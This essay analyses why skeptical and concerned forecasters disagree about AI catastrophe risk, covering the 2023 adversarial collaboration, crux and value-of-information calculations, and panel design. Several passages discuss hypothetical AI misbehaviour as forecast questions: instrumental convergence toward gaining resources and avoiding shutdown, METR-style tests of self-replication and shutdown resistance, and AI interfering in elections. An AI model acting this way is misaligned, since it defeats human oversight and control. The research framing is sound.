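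These are participants' own accounts of why they changed their forecasts, and they may find it easier to attribute a change to the news than to an opponent. The debate may also have affected how they interpreted the news. One concerned participant, whose forecast fell from 21 to 18 percent, had left regulation out of their original reasoning. Skeptics often argued that the concerned side neglected how people would respond to danger, which may have drawn this participant's attention to regulation.

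Like the tournament, the study had no control group, so the debate could have caused all, some or none of the five-point drop. The debate could even have made the drop smaller than it would have been from the news alone.

The choice of participants also limits the results. The organizers picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Every concerned participant was a domain expert and most skeptics were superforecasters, so the study can't separate people's views from their professional backgrounds. But the organizers also picked people who were good at working with opponents. The study is fair evidence that a gap this large can survive two months of serious discussion, even among cooperative people. It can't show how often that happens or how discussion affects people with more moderate views.

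Small revisions were common. Leaving out the typing error, 15 of the 22 participants revised their forecasts, while only about a third of the scientists surveyed by Isch and colleagues reported that an adversarial collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs. The comparison is loose, because a move from 0.10 to 0.12 percent counts as a revision in the 2023 collaboration, but the surveyed scientists probably wouldn't have mentioned a change that small.

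### Persistence or entrenchment?

If the debate had entrenched people, the concerned should have become more worried and the skeptics less. None of the concerned did. Four skeptics moved away from the other camp, but their explanations don't sound like digging in:

- One fell from 3 to 2 percent. They had first become more worried after a discussion, then less so because they expected regulation to slow open-source AI.
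- One fell from 1.5 to 1 percent to match their own calculations on a related question.
- One fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percent after deciding that they had been padding the number.
- One fell from 0.1 to 0.02 percent. They gave no reason for the original cut, but later doubled their forecast because most people were above them.

The participants' views persisted, with little sign of entrenchment. But people can become more certain of a forecast without changing it, and the published before-and-after figures would not show that.

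The two camps' final forecasts nearly overlapped. The least worried member of the concerned group put the risk at 2.4 percent, and the most worried skeptic put it at 2 percent. Members of the same camp often disagreed more than those two did. The skeptics' forecasts alone ranged from 0.0001 to 2 percent, a factor of 20,000.

### Did they need more time, or misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against these two explanations "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. Eighty hours is a lot of time for a skeptic to spend on the subject, so simple ignorance is unlikely to explain these participants' skepticism. But the concerned participants spent about four hours a week, including time for dozens of forecasts.

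At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for worry is largely theoretical. Skeptics knew that the other side pointed to fast progress, commercial pressure and the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment). But the researchers judged the match themselves and had no earlier survey for comparison. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them.

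A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left out the first point on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. This may be the most important point on the list. One concerned participant explained that skeptics tend to list the steps needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the steps needed for survival. If there are five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 3 percent if all five have to go wrong to cause it, but about 97 percent if all five have to go right to avoid it. The estimates differ because each side treats a different outcome as the default, which someone can miss even when restating an opponent's arguments accurately.

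### Different expectations about the long run

The two camps did not disagree about whether very capable AI is coming. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. (A question about the next few years could not explain much of the dispute either. The best one the participants found would remove only about 5 percent of a typical pair's disagreement.)

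The concerned and skeptical participants disagreed about what advanced AI systems would do. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, compared with about 0.02 percent for the median skeptic. Their forecasts of extinction caused by people deliberately using AI were much closer, at 0.5 and 0.03 percent. Skeptics were slightly more worried than concerned participants that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state.

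Much of the argument was about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Concerned participants thought this would make humans an obstacle to many possible goals. Skeptics replied that the theory shows only that such behavior is possible, not that it is likely, and that deception and violence have significant drawbacks even for a machine.

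The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never." In interviews, skeptics said that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

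At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country. The median country's average was about 5.7 at the time.

| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
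| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100 gives the study's most hopeful result, a 40 percent chance of severe harm according to the concerned group and 30 percent according to the skeptics. The skeptics' figure is shaky because their medians for the three periods add up to about 40 percent, and all four of their medians add up to about 110 percent. Medians don't have to add up to 100, since each can come from a different person's forecast, but the skeptics' figure could reasonably have been closer to 40 percent.

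The result also combines two changes to the question, a wider definition of harm and a deadline extended by centuries. The wider definition does more to reduce the ratio between the camps' forecasts, cutting it from 167 to less than 5 with the deadline still at 2100. The later deadline then cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the later deadline then reduces it to 10. People making decisions this decade therefore still face two very different forecasts for this century.

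### Different worldviews

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyzes arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast and classifies their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. These categories also help locate the disagreement in the 2023 study.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The organizers also asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period, a question whose answer didn't depend on whether a few people survived. The median forecasts were still 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics. The two groups showed little sign of disagreeing about morals. Many skeptics thought their own forecasts were alarmingly high, and one argued that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The groups differed most about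 causes, such as what would lead an AI system to act against people and whether society would respond in time.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that these causal claims stem from more general habits of thought. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter.

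Commenters on the institute's summary reasonably objected that if concerned people trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, they don't have a different worldview and may just be making an exception for an idea they like. Another commenter replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent can't support the prediction. Testing the objection would require asking the same people about unrelated subjects, which Rosenberg and colleagues list as future work. Until someone does, the term "worldview" does little to explain the remaining disagreement.

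A survey of a different population suggests that ignorance plays a larger role in disagreement about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, while people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

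The direction of causation is unclear, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample and came mostly from one fellowship program, could also explain some of the pattern. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted took part. Still, the two studies are compatible, because many machine-learning researchers may dismiss the risk without knowing the arguments, while the skeptics in the 2023 study learned them and remained unconvinced.

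### How the same evidence can leave people apart

People can disagree for a long time without being stubborn, even if they update by Bayes' theorem. The final medians were 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics. If both sides learn something they agree is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, a concerned person at the median should rise to 33 percent and a skeptic to 0.24 percent. The gap grows from 20 to 33 percentage points, but it stays at 5.34 in log-odds because both have doubled their odds. People who start apart and agree about what the evidence means will never reduce their log-odds gap by sharing evidence. To reach 20 percent, the skeptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and the same evidence would take the concerned person to 98 percent.

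The log-odds gap can shrink if the two sides interpret evidence differently. Suppose governments begin to take AI risk seriously after prominent researchers warn about it. A concerned person who had expected society to ignore the danger might consider this response only three-quarters as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and drop from 20 to 16 percent. A skeptic might give more weight to the warnings, consider the news one and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and rise from 0.12 to 0.18 percent. Similarly, in 2023, three concerned participants became less worried because of the public response, while one skeptic became more worried, partly because of warnings from AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton. With other assumptions, the same news can widen the gap. The skeptic who expected regulation to slow AI became less worried.

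*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must agree if they start from identical probabilities, know each other's conclusions and know each other to be rational. It also calls the assumption of identical starting points problematic, and the participants in this study plainly did not meet it. On the Bayesian account, their lasting disagreement could therefore be reasonable, although this doesn't show that both starting points were reasonable.

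### The case for motivated reasoning and group loyalty

The Forecasting Research Institute itself asks how much of the disagreement comes from factors other than evidence, and points to research on motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they want. The study had the conditions for it. Nobody will find out who was right for decades, and Karger and colleagues expect people in that situation to look for confirmation instead of the truth. Participants had also joined the study as members of a camp, some called the camps "teams," and moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative.

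Participants showed signs of group loyalty in whom they trusted. Each camp expected to learn more if experts on its own side changed their minds than if experts on the other side did. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered said they would not change their forecast at all if leading alignment researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust in the experts' reasoning explains this better than social pressure does, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably seen something new. But if people trust only those who already agree with them, the effect is much the same as that of social pressure.

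The failure to persuade the skeptics is weaker evidence against the arguments than one commenter suggested. The commenter considered it strong evidence because the concerned participants have more at stake. If they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1 to 2 percent. But superforecasters also have reputations to protect, and they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

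The changes in forecasts are some evidence against strong loyalty among participants to their camp. Every concerned participant who changed their forecast moved toward the other camp, as did half or slightly more of the skeptics who changed theirs for a reason other than a typing error. Loyalty could still have kept those changes small. To detect that, researchers would have to show participants equally good evidence for each side and check whether they discounted the evidence against their own view, which this study did not do.

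Participants may not have known what influenced their forecasts. Concerned forecasters often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates substantially that spring because policymakers had started paying attention.

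## Questions whose answers would change minds

Participants in the 2023 collaboration devoted much of their work to looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. Two people who disagree about the risk by 2100 may still be able to name an event, check by 2030 whether it has happened, and say in advance how each outcome would change their own forecasts.

### How to look for a crux

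The participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas from calls and forum threads. Every two weeks, the organizers turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They answered 33 questions this way and spent about an hour on each of four more. All but one of the questions resolve by around 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the page that holds the study's data and code, lists the three probabilities that each participant gave. U stands for the main event, an AI catastrophe by 2100, and C for the possible crux:

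- P(U), the participant's current forecast of the main event
- P(C), the chance that the crux happens
- P(U|C), what the forecast of the main event would be if the crux happened

The organizers calculated the missing fourth number, the forecast if the crux does not happen. They could do this because the forecasts after each answer have to average out to the current one:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C).

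Some answers break this rule. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and a crux a 20 percent chance, then says the crux would raise their forecast to 10 percent. A fifth of 10 percent is 2 percent, so the chance of catastrophe must be at least 2 percent, which contradicts the original 1 percent forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2 percent of the total.

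By the same rule, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot coherently see more than a 10 percent chance of finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 percent. A good crux therefore has to be reasonably likely as well as important. The median skeptic would have moved from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, but gave those disasters only a 0.25 percent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and rank them separately.

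### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their forecast. The 2024 report uses a version based on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. VOI is the improvement in that score that the person expects from learning the answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C) ‖ P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)].

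KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no event,

KL[a ‖ b] = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

with logarithms to base 10. If the answer would leave a forecast unchanged, both divergences are zero and so is the VOI. One skeptic, for example, put the main risk at 3 percent whether or not AI came to play a large part in major cyberattacks.

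The report gives an example for each camp. The concerned person starts at 25 percent and gives the crux a 20 percent chance. They would fall to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The average comes out right:

0.2 × 0.062 + 0.8 × 0.297 = 0.0124 + 0.2376 = 0.25.

The divergence from 25 percent is 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

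The skeptic starts at 1 percent, also gives their crux a 20 percent chance, and would move to 3.37 or 0.41 percent:

0.2 × 0.0337 + 0.8 × 0.0041 = 0.00674 + 0.00328 = 0.01002

VOI = 0.2 × 0.00761 + 0.8 × 0.00098 = 0.0023.

The average rounds to 1 percent. The skeptic's VOI is less than a fifth of the concerned person's, but the skeptic was also less uncertain to begin with. To adjust for this, the report divides each person's VOI by the maximum possible for that person, which is the VOI of learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

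| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| VOI of the crux | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Largest possible VOI | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the largest possible | 5.2% | 9.5% |

These examples roughly match the best question for the median participant in each camp, but the best question differed from person to person. No single question resolving by 2030 did as well for a whole camp. The concerned camp's top question was worth 2.4 percent of the maximum to its median member, and the skeptics' top question was worth 1.15 percent to theirs.

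A more systematic search may find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts on them. The average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That is a large improvement, but only eight people supplied the forecasts, and the new questions could still be weak if the platform questions were almost uninformative.

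### Value of discrimination

VOI describes one person. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a crux should change the gap between two people. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is

D = KL[a ‖ b] + KL[b ‖ a],

which simplifies to the gap between the two forecasts multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. Then

VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if C does not happen].

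The two people may disagree about how likely the crux is, so p combines their probabilities. Its odds are the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two.

A question has a positive VOD if two forecasters should disagree less once they know its answer, and the report calls such a question a convergent crux. In an invented example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both would put it at 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent, so learning whether it happened would almost end their disagreement.

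The participants found nothing close to this. Their best convergent crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The study calls METR by its earlier name, ARC Evals. The organizers calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The METR question, counting both its quick and in-depth versions, was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

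For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the report calls Yael and Blake, the forecasts were as follows.

| | Now | If the evaluator finds these abilities | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement, D | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance and Blake gave it 15 percent, which combine to 22.17 percent. The VOD is therefore

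0.493 − (0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401) = 0.026,

or 5.35 percent of their current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and report an expected reduction of about 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps directly gives an even smaller reduction, of about 1.0.

Even this small reduction depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely the finding is. Each person's forecasts after the two possible answers must average out to their current forecast. If both gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap therefore could not shrink, whether measured in percentage points or by D. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability of 31.5 percent and falls by 1.8 points using Blake's 15 percent.

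The best candidates for a convergent crux are therefore events that one side expects much more than the other and that both would interpret the same way. The arrival of very capable AI by 2100, for example, can't do much to bring the camps together, because both already give it about a 90 percent chance.

The METR question also wouldn't move both camps toward the middle. If evaluators find the three abilities, nearly everyone becomes more worried, and Yael and Blake end up further apart. The camps are expected to converge because the more likely answer is that evaluators won't find these abilities, which would make people like Yael a little less worried. A few concerned participants thought a positive finding might instead be reassuring, since it would show that the tests work.

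### Why each side wanted different answers

Apart from questions about whether trusted experts would change their minds, the two camps' five most informative questions had nothing in common. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether people could control advanced AI. If most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem came to agree on a solution in principle, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25 to 2 percent. The median skeptic gave this the same 5 percent chance of happening but would not have changed their forecast at all. (War between major powers also mattered to the concerned camp, whose median would have risen to 40 percent.)

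The skeptics wanted to know whether AI could kill everyone and whether it would try. Their best questions were about progress in lethal technology, AI interfering in an election on its own initiative, and developers having to shut down a power-seeking system. These questions follow from the skeptics' reasons for doubt. Someone who thinks killing everyone is nearly impossible learns little from an advance in alignment. News about weapons is similarly uninformative to someone who thinks a superhuman AI would easily find a way.

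*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes this as a difference in how people break up a problem. If the two sides model the world differently, asking both about the same events may not show why they disagree. The essay suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown. For example, a skeptic could estimate the probability of each item on a concerned person's list of things that must go right for humanity to survive. This might locate the disagreement more exactly than another question about 2030, but the 2023 study did not test it.

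Several much-discussed topics were poor cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median participant in either camp, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year and whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI systems. Many participants thought 4 percent growth could happen without AI. Wording caused some of the failures. Both camps considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it scored zero. One participant in the concerned camp explained that such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

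With only 11 people per camp, chance also affected the rankings. The organizers repeatedly resampled their data to see which questions stayed near the top. The concerned camp's leading questions mostly stayed there, but the order of many other questions was close to random.

### Questions that would push people apart

A divergent crux has a negative VOD, which means two people should disagree more once they know the answer. The strongest one was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of AI risk by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30 percent and would lower that to 15 percent if the researchers did so, or raise it to 33.8 percent if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001 percent and would not change that estimate either way.

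If the researchers became less worried, Riley's and Claire's forecasts would be closer together, but Riley gave this only a 20 percent chance and Claire 1 percent. The researchers probably won't become less worried, which would leave Riley more worried and Claire's view unchanged, so the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

A question can also divide people because they read the same event in opposite ways. Participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year up to 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 percent chance and the median skeptic 2 percent. Despite this gap, the question is not a convergent crux. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less and four said it would make no difference. The concerned participants split six to five. Some participants thought such growth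 would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. The question, which has a later deadline than the rest, was the most informative one to the concerned participants, but its answer would widen the disagreement between the median concerned participant and the median skeptic.

Divergent cruxes can improve forecasts even though they don't help end a dispute. When two people discover that they would draw opposite conclusions from an economic boom, they have something specific to argue about now.

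### Would people change their forecasts as they predict?

VOI and VOD depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. The best evidence that they may not know comes from a question about the two AI disasters, which the organizers asked twice. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 37 percent if the disasters happened. In the hour-long version, the median was 17 percent, below the camp's starting forecast. One participant said 90 percent and another said 6.

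After thinking for longer, the median participant thus saw a disaster as good news rather than bad. One possible reason is that a disaster suggests AI is dangerous but might also provoke a crackdown, and it takes time to weigh the two. The later answers may be better, but a measure that changes direction between ten minutes and an hour is a poor guide to what someone will believe in 2030. The concerned participants' unexpected reactions to policy news that spring also suggest that people's answers are a poor guide to their later beliefs.

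The wording is also ambiguous. "If the government passes strict AI rules" could mean that the rules pass and everything else stays the same, in which case they may reduce the risk. It could also mean that AI has become alarming enough for such rules to pass. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants read it the second way, so the answers don't show which policies participants considered good.

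People also imagine different versions of the same event. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned participant may picture a system defying a government, while a skeptic may picture a minor lab result that barely meets the definition. They could give very different conditional forecasts and still react the same way if the event happened.

Finally, the organizers asked about one crux at a time. If evaluators find dangerous abilities in 2028, AI may well also be improving its own software by then, and the two findings together could change someone's forecast by more or less than the separate answers suggest. So the small effect of each crux doesn't show that everything people learn by 2030 will have a small combined effect.

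### The METR question in December 2026

The METR question appears to be unresolved. For a positive answer, an evaluator must show, in the real world or a close simulation, that leading models can do all three of the following: make workable plans to copy themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need, such as money or computing power, and successfully resist being shut down outside a controlled setting.

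Published evaluations usually test pieces of this, such as whether a model can copy files to a new server or whether it interferes with a shutdown command in a staged task. No evaluator appears to have published the combined conclusion. The question could resolve positively at any time, but it can't resolve negatively until the deadline of December 31, 2030. Most of the convergence that Yael and Blake can expect would come from a negative answer, which is four years away.

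METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Models that can work longer without help are probably closer to being able to replicate themselves, but the time horizon does not measure whether they can acquire resources or survive an attempt to shut them down.

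The third condition is also vague. A model might meet it by renting space from several cloud providers and restarting from a spare copy whenever someone deletes one. On a stricter reading, the model would have to break into secure computing centers and run there undetected, which is much harder. The evaluator decides what counts, so a positive result might not settle the argument. One skeptic had already objected that a model could meet all three conditions by a narrow margin, and that none of them requires it to harm anyone.

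### Did forecasts change as AI improved?

The best way to find out whether events change minds is to ask the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the general public. The institute plans to run the panel for three years.

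In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists used a scale that places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table covers people who answered both times.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
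| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because superforecasters raised their estimates twice as much as experts did. They had a larger error to correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts in the 2022 tournament. Nobody required the panelists to debate each other, so two groups can converge without structured dissent when they can learn from events. Most individual changes were small, however, with about three-quarters of panelists staying within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 11 percent lowered their forecast by more than one level.

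This is evidence about the size of AI's effects, not about danger. In the same survey, about 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Someone who moves from "as important as credit cards" to "as important as electricity" may not have changed their forecast of catastrophe.

The panel first answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026, so there is no earlier round to compare. The median expert's forecasts for 2100 were 2 percent with slow AI progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, both below the AI experts' 12 percent in 2022. These figures don't suggest rising alarm, but the two groups contained different people. Superforecasters were no less concerned than experts about smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion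 in damage, the median superforecaster gave it a 70 percent chance and the median expert 62 percent.

The panel's two scenarios also suggest a better crux than most of those from 2023. For someone who accepts the forecasts of 2 and 10 percent and considers the scenarios equally likely, learning the pace of progress has a VOI of 0.0067, about 7 percent of the maximum. The METR question's VOI was 1.35 percent of the maximum among concerned participants. The equal odds are an assumption, but the comparison suggests that a broad question about capabilities can be more informative than a narrow one about a particular test.

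None of this shows whether either camp from the 2023 study has changed its mind. The institute does not appear to have published a new survey of those 22 people. Their conditional forecasts are on record, so asking them again would show whether their views have changed and how well they predicted any change.

Outside the forecasting studies, two prominent groups with opposing views wrote a joint statement in late 2025 on where they agreed. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a far more capable kind, which they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon.

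The statement lists points of agreement but gives no before-and-after probabilities of catastrophe, so it isn't evidence that anyone revised a risk forecast. It does resemble a good convergent crux, because the two groups disagree about how likely an event is and partly agree about what it would mean. To become one, it would need a test for strong AGI that both groups accept, and a forecast from each group of how dangerous the world would be if a system passed.

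## Designing disagreement among AI risk forecasters

Nobody has shown that any debate procedure makes long-range AI forecasts more accurate. Anyone who runs a panel on AI risk therefore has to use methods that researchers tested on other tasks, such as choosing a pilot or forecasting world politics. The table lists eight steps for a panel of six people with one main question. The hours are rough planning figures, and the last column covers accuracy only.

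| Step | Hours per panelist | Organizers' hours | Confidence that it improves the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the outcome and date | 0.5 | 10 | High |
| 2. Record private forecasts | 1 | 2 | High |
| 3. Recruit people who really disagree | 0 | 8 | Moderate |
| 4. Exchange anonymous reasons | 4 | 4 | Moderate |
| 5. Restate the other side's case | 2 | 6 | Low |
| 6. Look for cruxes | 3 | 6 | Low |
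| 7. Revise in private | 0.5 | 1 | Moderate |
| 8. Publish the aggregate and the spread | 0 | 3 | High for combining forecasts, low for any one formula |

### Why each step is there

A vaguely defined outcome creates disagreement that debate cannot settle. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts in a Delphi study gave an average chance of 21.5 percent that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. But the Delphi study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harms such as global democratic collapse as a catastrophe, while the institute counted only the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The studies also asked different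 people, and one figure is a mean and the other a median, but the definitions probably explain much of the difference. Even a detailed definition can leave gaps. The Delphi study's second-worst level of financial loss ended at $10 billion and its worst began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither.

Organizers should collect private forecasts from a wider pool, perhaps 60 people, before choosing the panel. These forecasts provide a baseline for measuring what the debate changed, and people who talk before making their own estimates tend to consider too narrow a range of answers. The organizers can then pick six people from different parts of the range, so that the panel includes people who really disagree. In Nemeth's experiments, real dissenters stimulated more thinking than people who were playing the role. Those experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they justify only moderate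 confidence that the same is true for a forecast for 2100.

Panelists next exchange written reasons under pseudonyms, at first without their numbers. If two people both say 5 percent, they may have read the same article or may have separate evidence, which should count for more. *Tell Me Why* (2025) treats written reasons as a way to reveal such overlap, and designs payments for them because they take effort to write. Hiding the numbers is practical on a large scale, though whether it makes forecasters more accurate is unknown. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* reports that in the last season of the US intelligence community's forecasting contest, readers rated 9,831 explanations without seeing the accompanying forecasts.

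Most Delphi panels stop after exchanging reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran a panel in which 214 experts completed all three rounds and still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They conclude that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them, and they suggest trying adversarial collaboration. A panel can borrow one part of that method by having each side write a summary of the other's case and revise it until the other side accepts it. The summary should include what the other side treats as the default outcome, since the 2023 skeptics left that out. This step will probably improve understanding, but nobody has tested whether it improves forecasts.

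When looking for cruxes, panelists also say how each possible answer to a question would change their forecast. The 2023 results suggest that the answer to one question will rarely bring the camps much closer. But working through the numbers can reveal an inconsistent forecast and show what two people disagree about. Panelists then revise their forecasts in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of an opponent.

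Finally, the organizers publish every forecast along with the aggregate, as the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) does. For accidental biological and chemical disasters, it lists forecasts of 10, 2 and 0.8 percent and an aggregate of 2.6 percent. A median and a range give readers less information. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute now runs a dashboard on which four AI models forecast an AI catastrophe by 2050, with a median of 6 percent and a range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so three of the models must have given at least about 4.5 percent. Most readers would not work out that only one model was far from the others.

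### Six invented forecasters

Suppose six panelists forecast whether AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chloe | 1% | 1% |
| Dev | 4% | 5% |
| Elena | 12% | 10% |
| Farid | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Median | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | 2.4% |

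After learning that AI agents attacked a company's servers, Dev raises his forecast by one point. Elena realizes from someone else's reasons that her forecast included disasters too small to count, and lowers it by two points. Farid had not considered how governments would respond. Ben and Chloe read everything but keep their forecasts the same.

Ana's revision comes from a crux, whether AI progress will be rapid until 2030. Ana gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and says that the risk of catastrophe would then be 1.5 percent. The overall risk must therefore be at least 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 percent, three times Ana's original forecast. Farid gives rapid progress a 60 percent chance, with a risk of 30 percent if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't:

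0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 percent.

These answers also show how much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI. If Farid accepted Ana's 20 percent chance of rapid progress, Farid's forecast would fall by half, to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 percent, which is still 33 times Ana's. Most of their disagreement is about how dangerous a fast-improving AI would be, so agreeing on how fast AI will improve would not resolve it.

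### How to combine forecasts that differ by a factor of 250

The mean and the median are familiar. To find the geometric mean of odds, the organizers convert each probability p into odds, multiply the n odds together and take the nth root:

O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

combined probability = O/(1 + O).

This is the same as averaging the log-odds. For the six original forecasts, O is 0.0214 and the combined probability is 2.1 percent.

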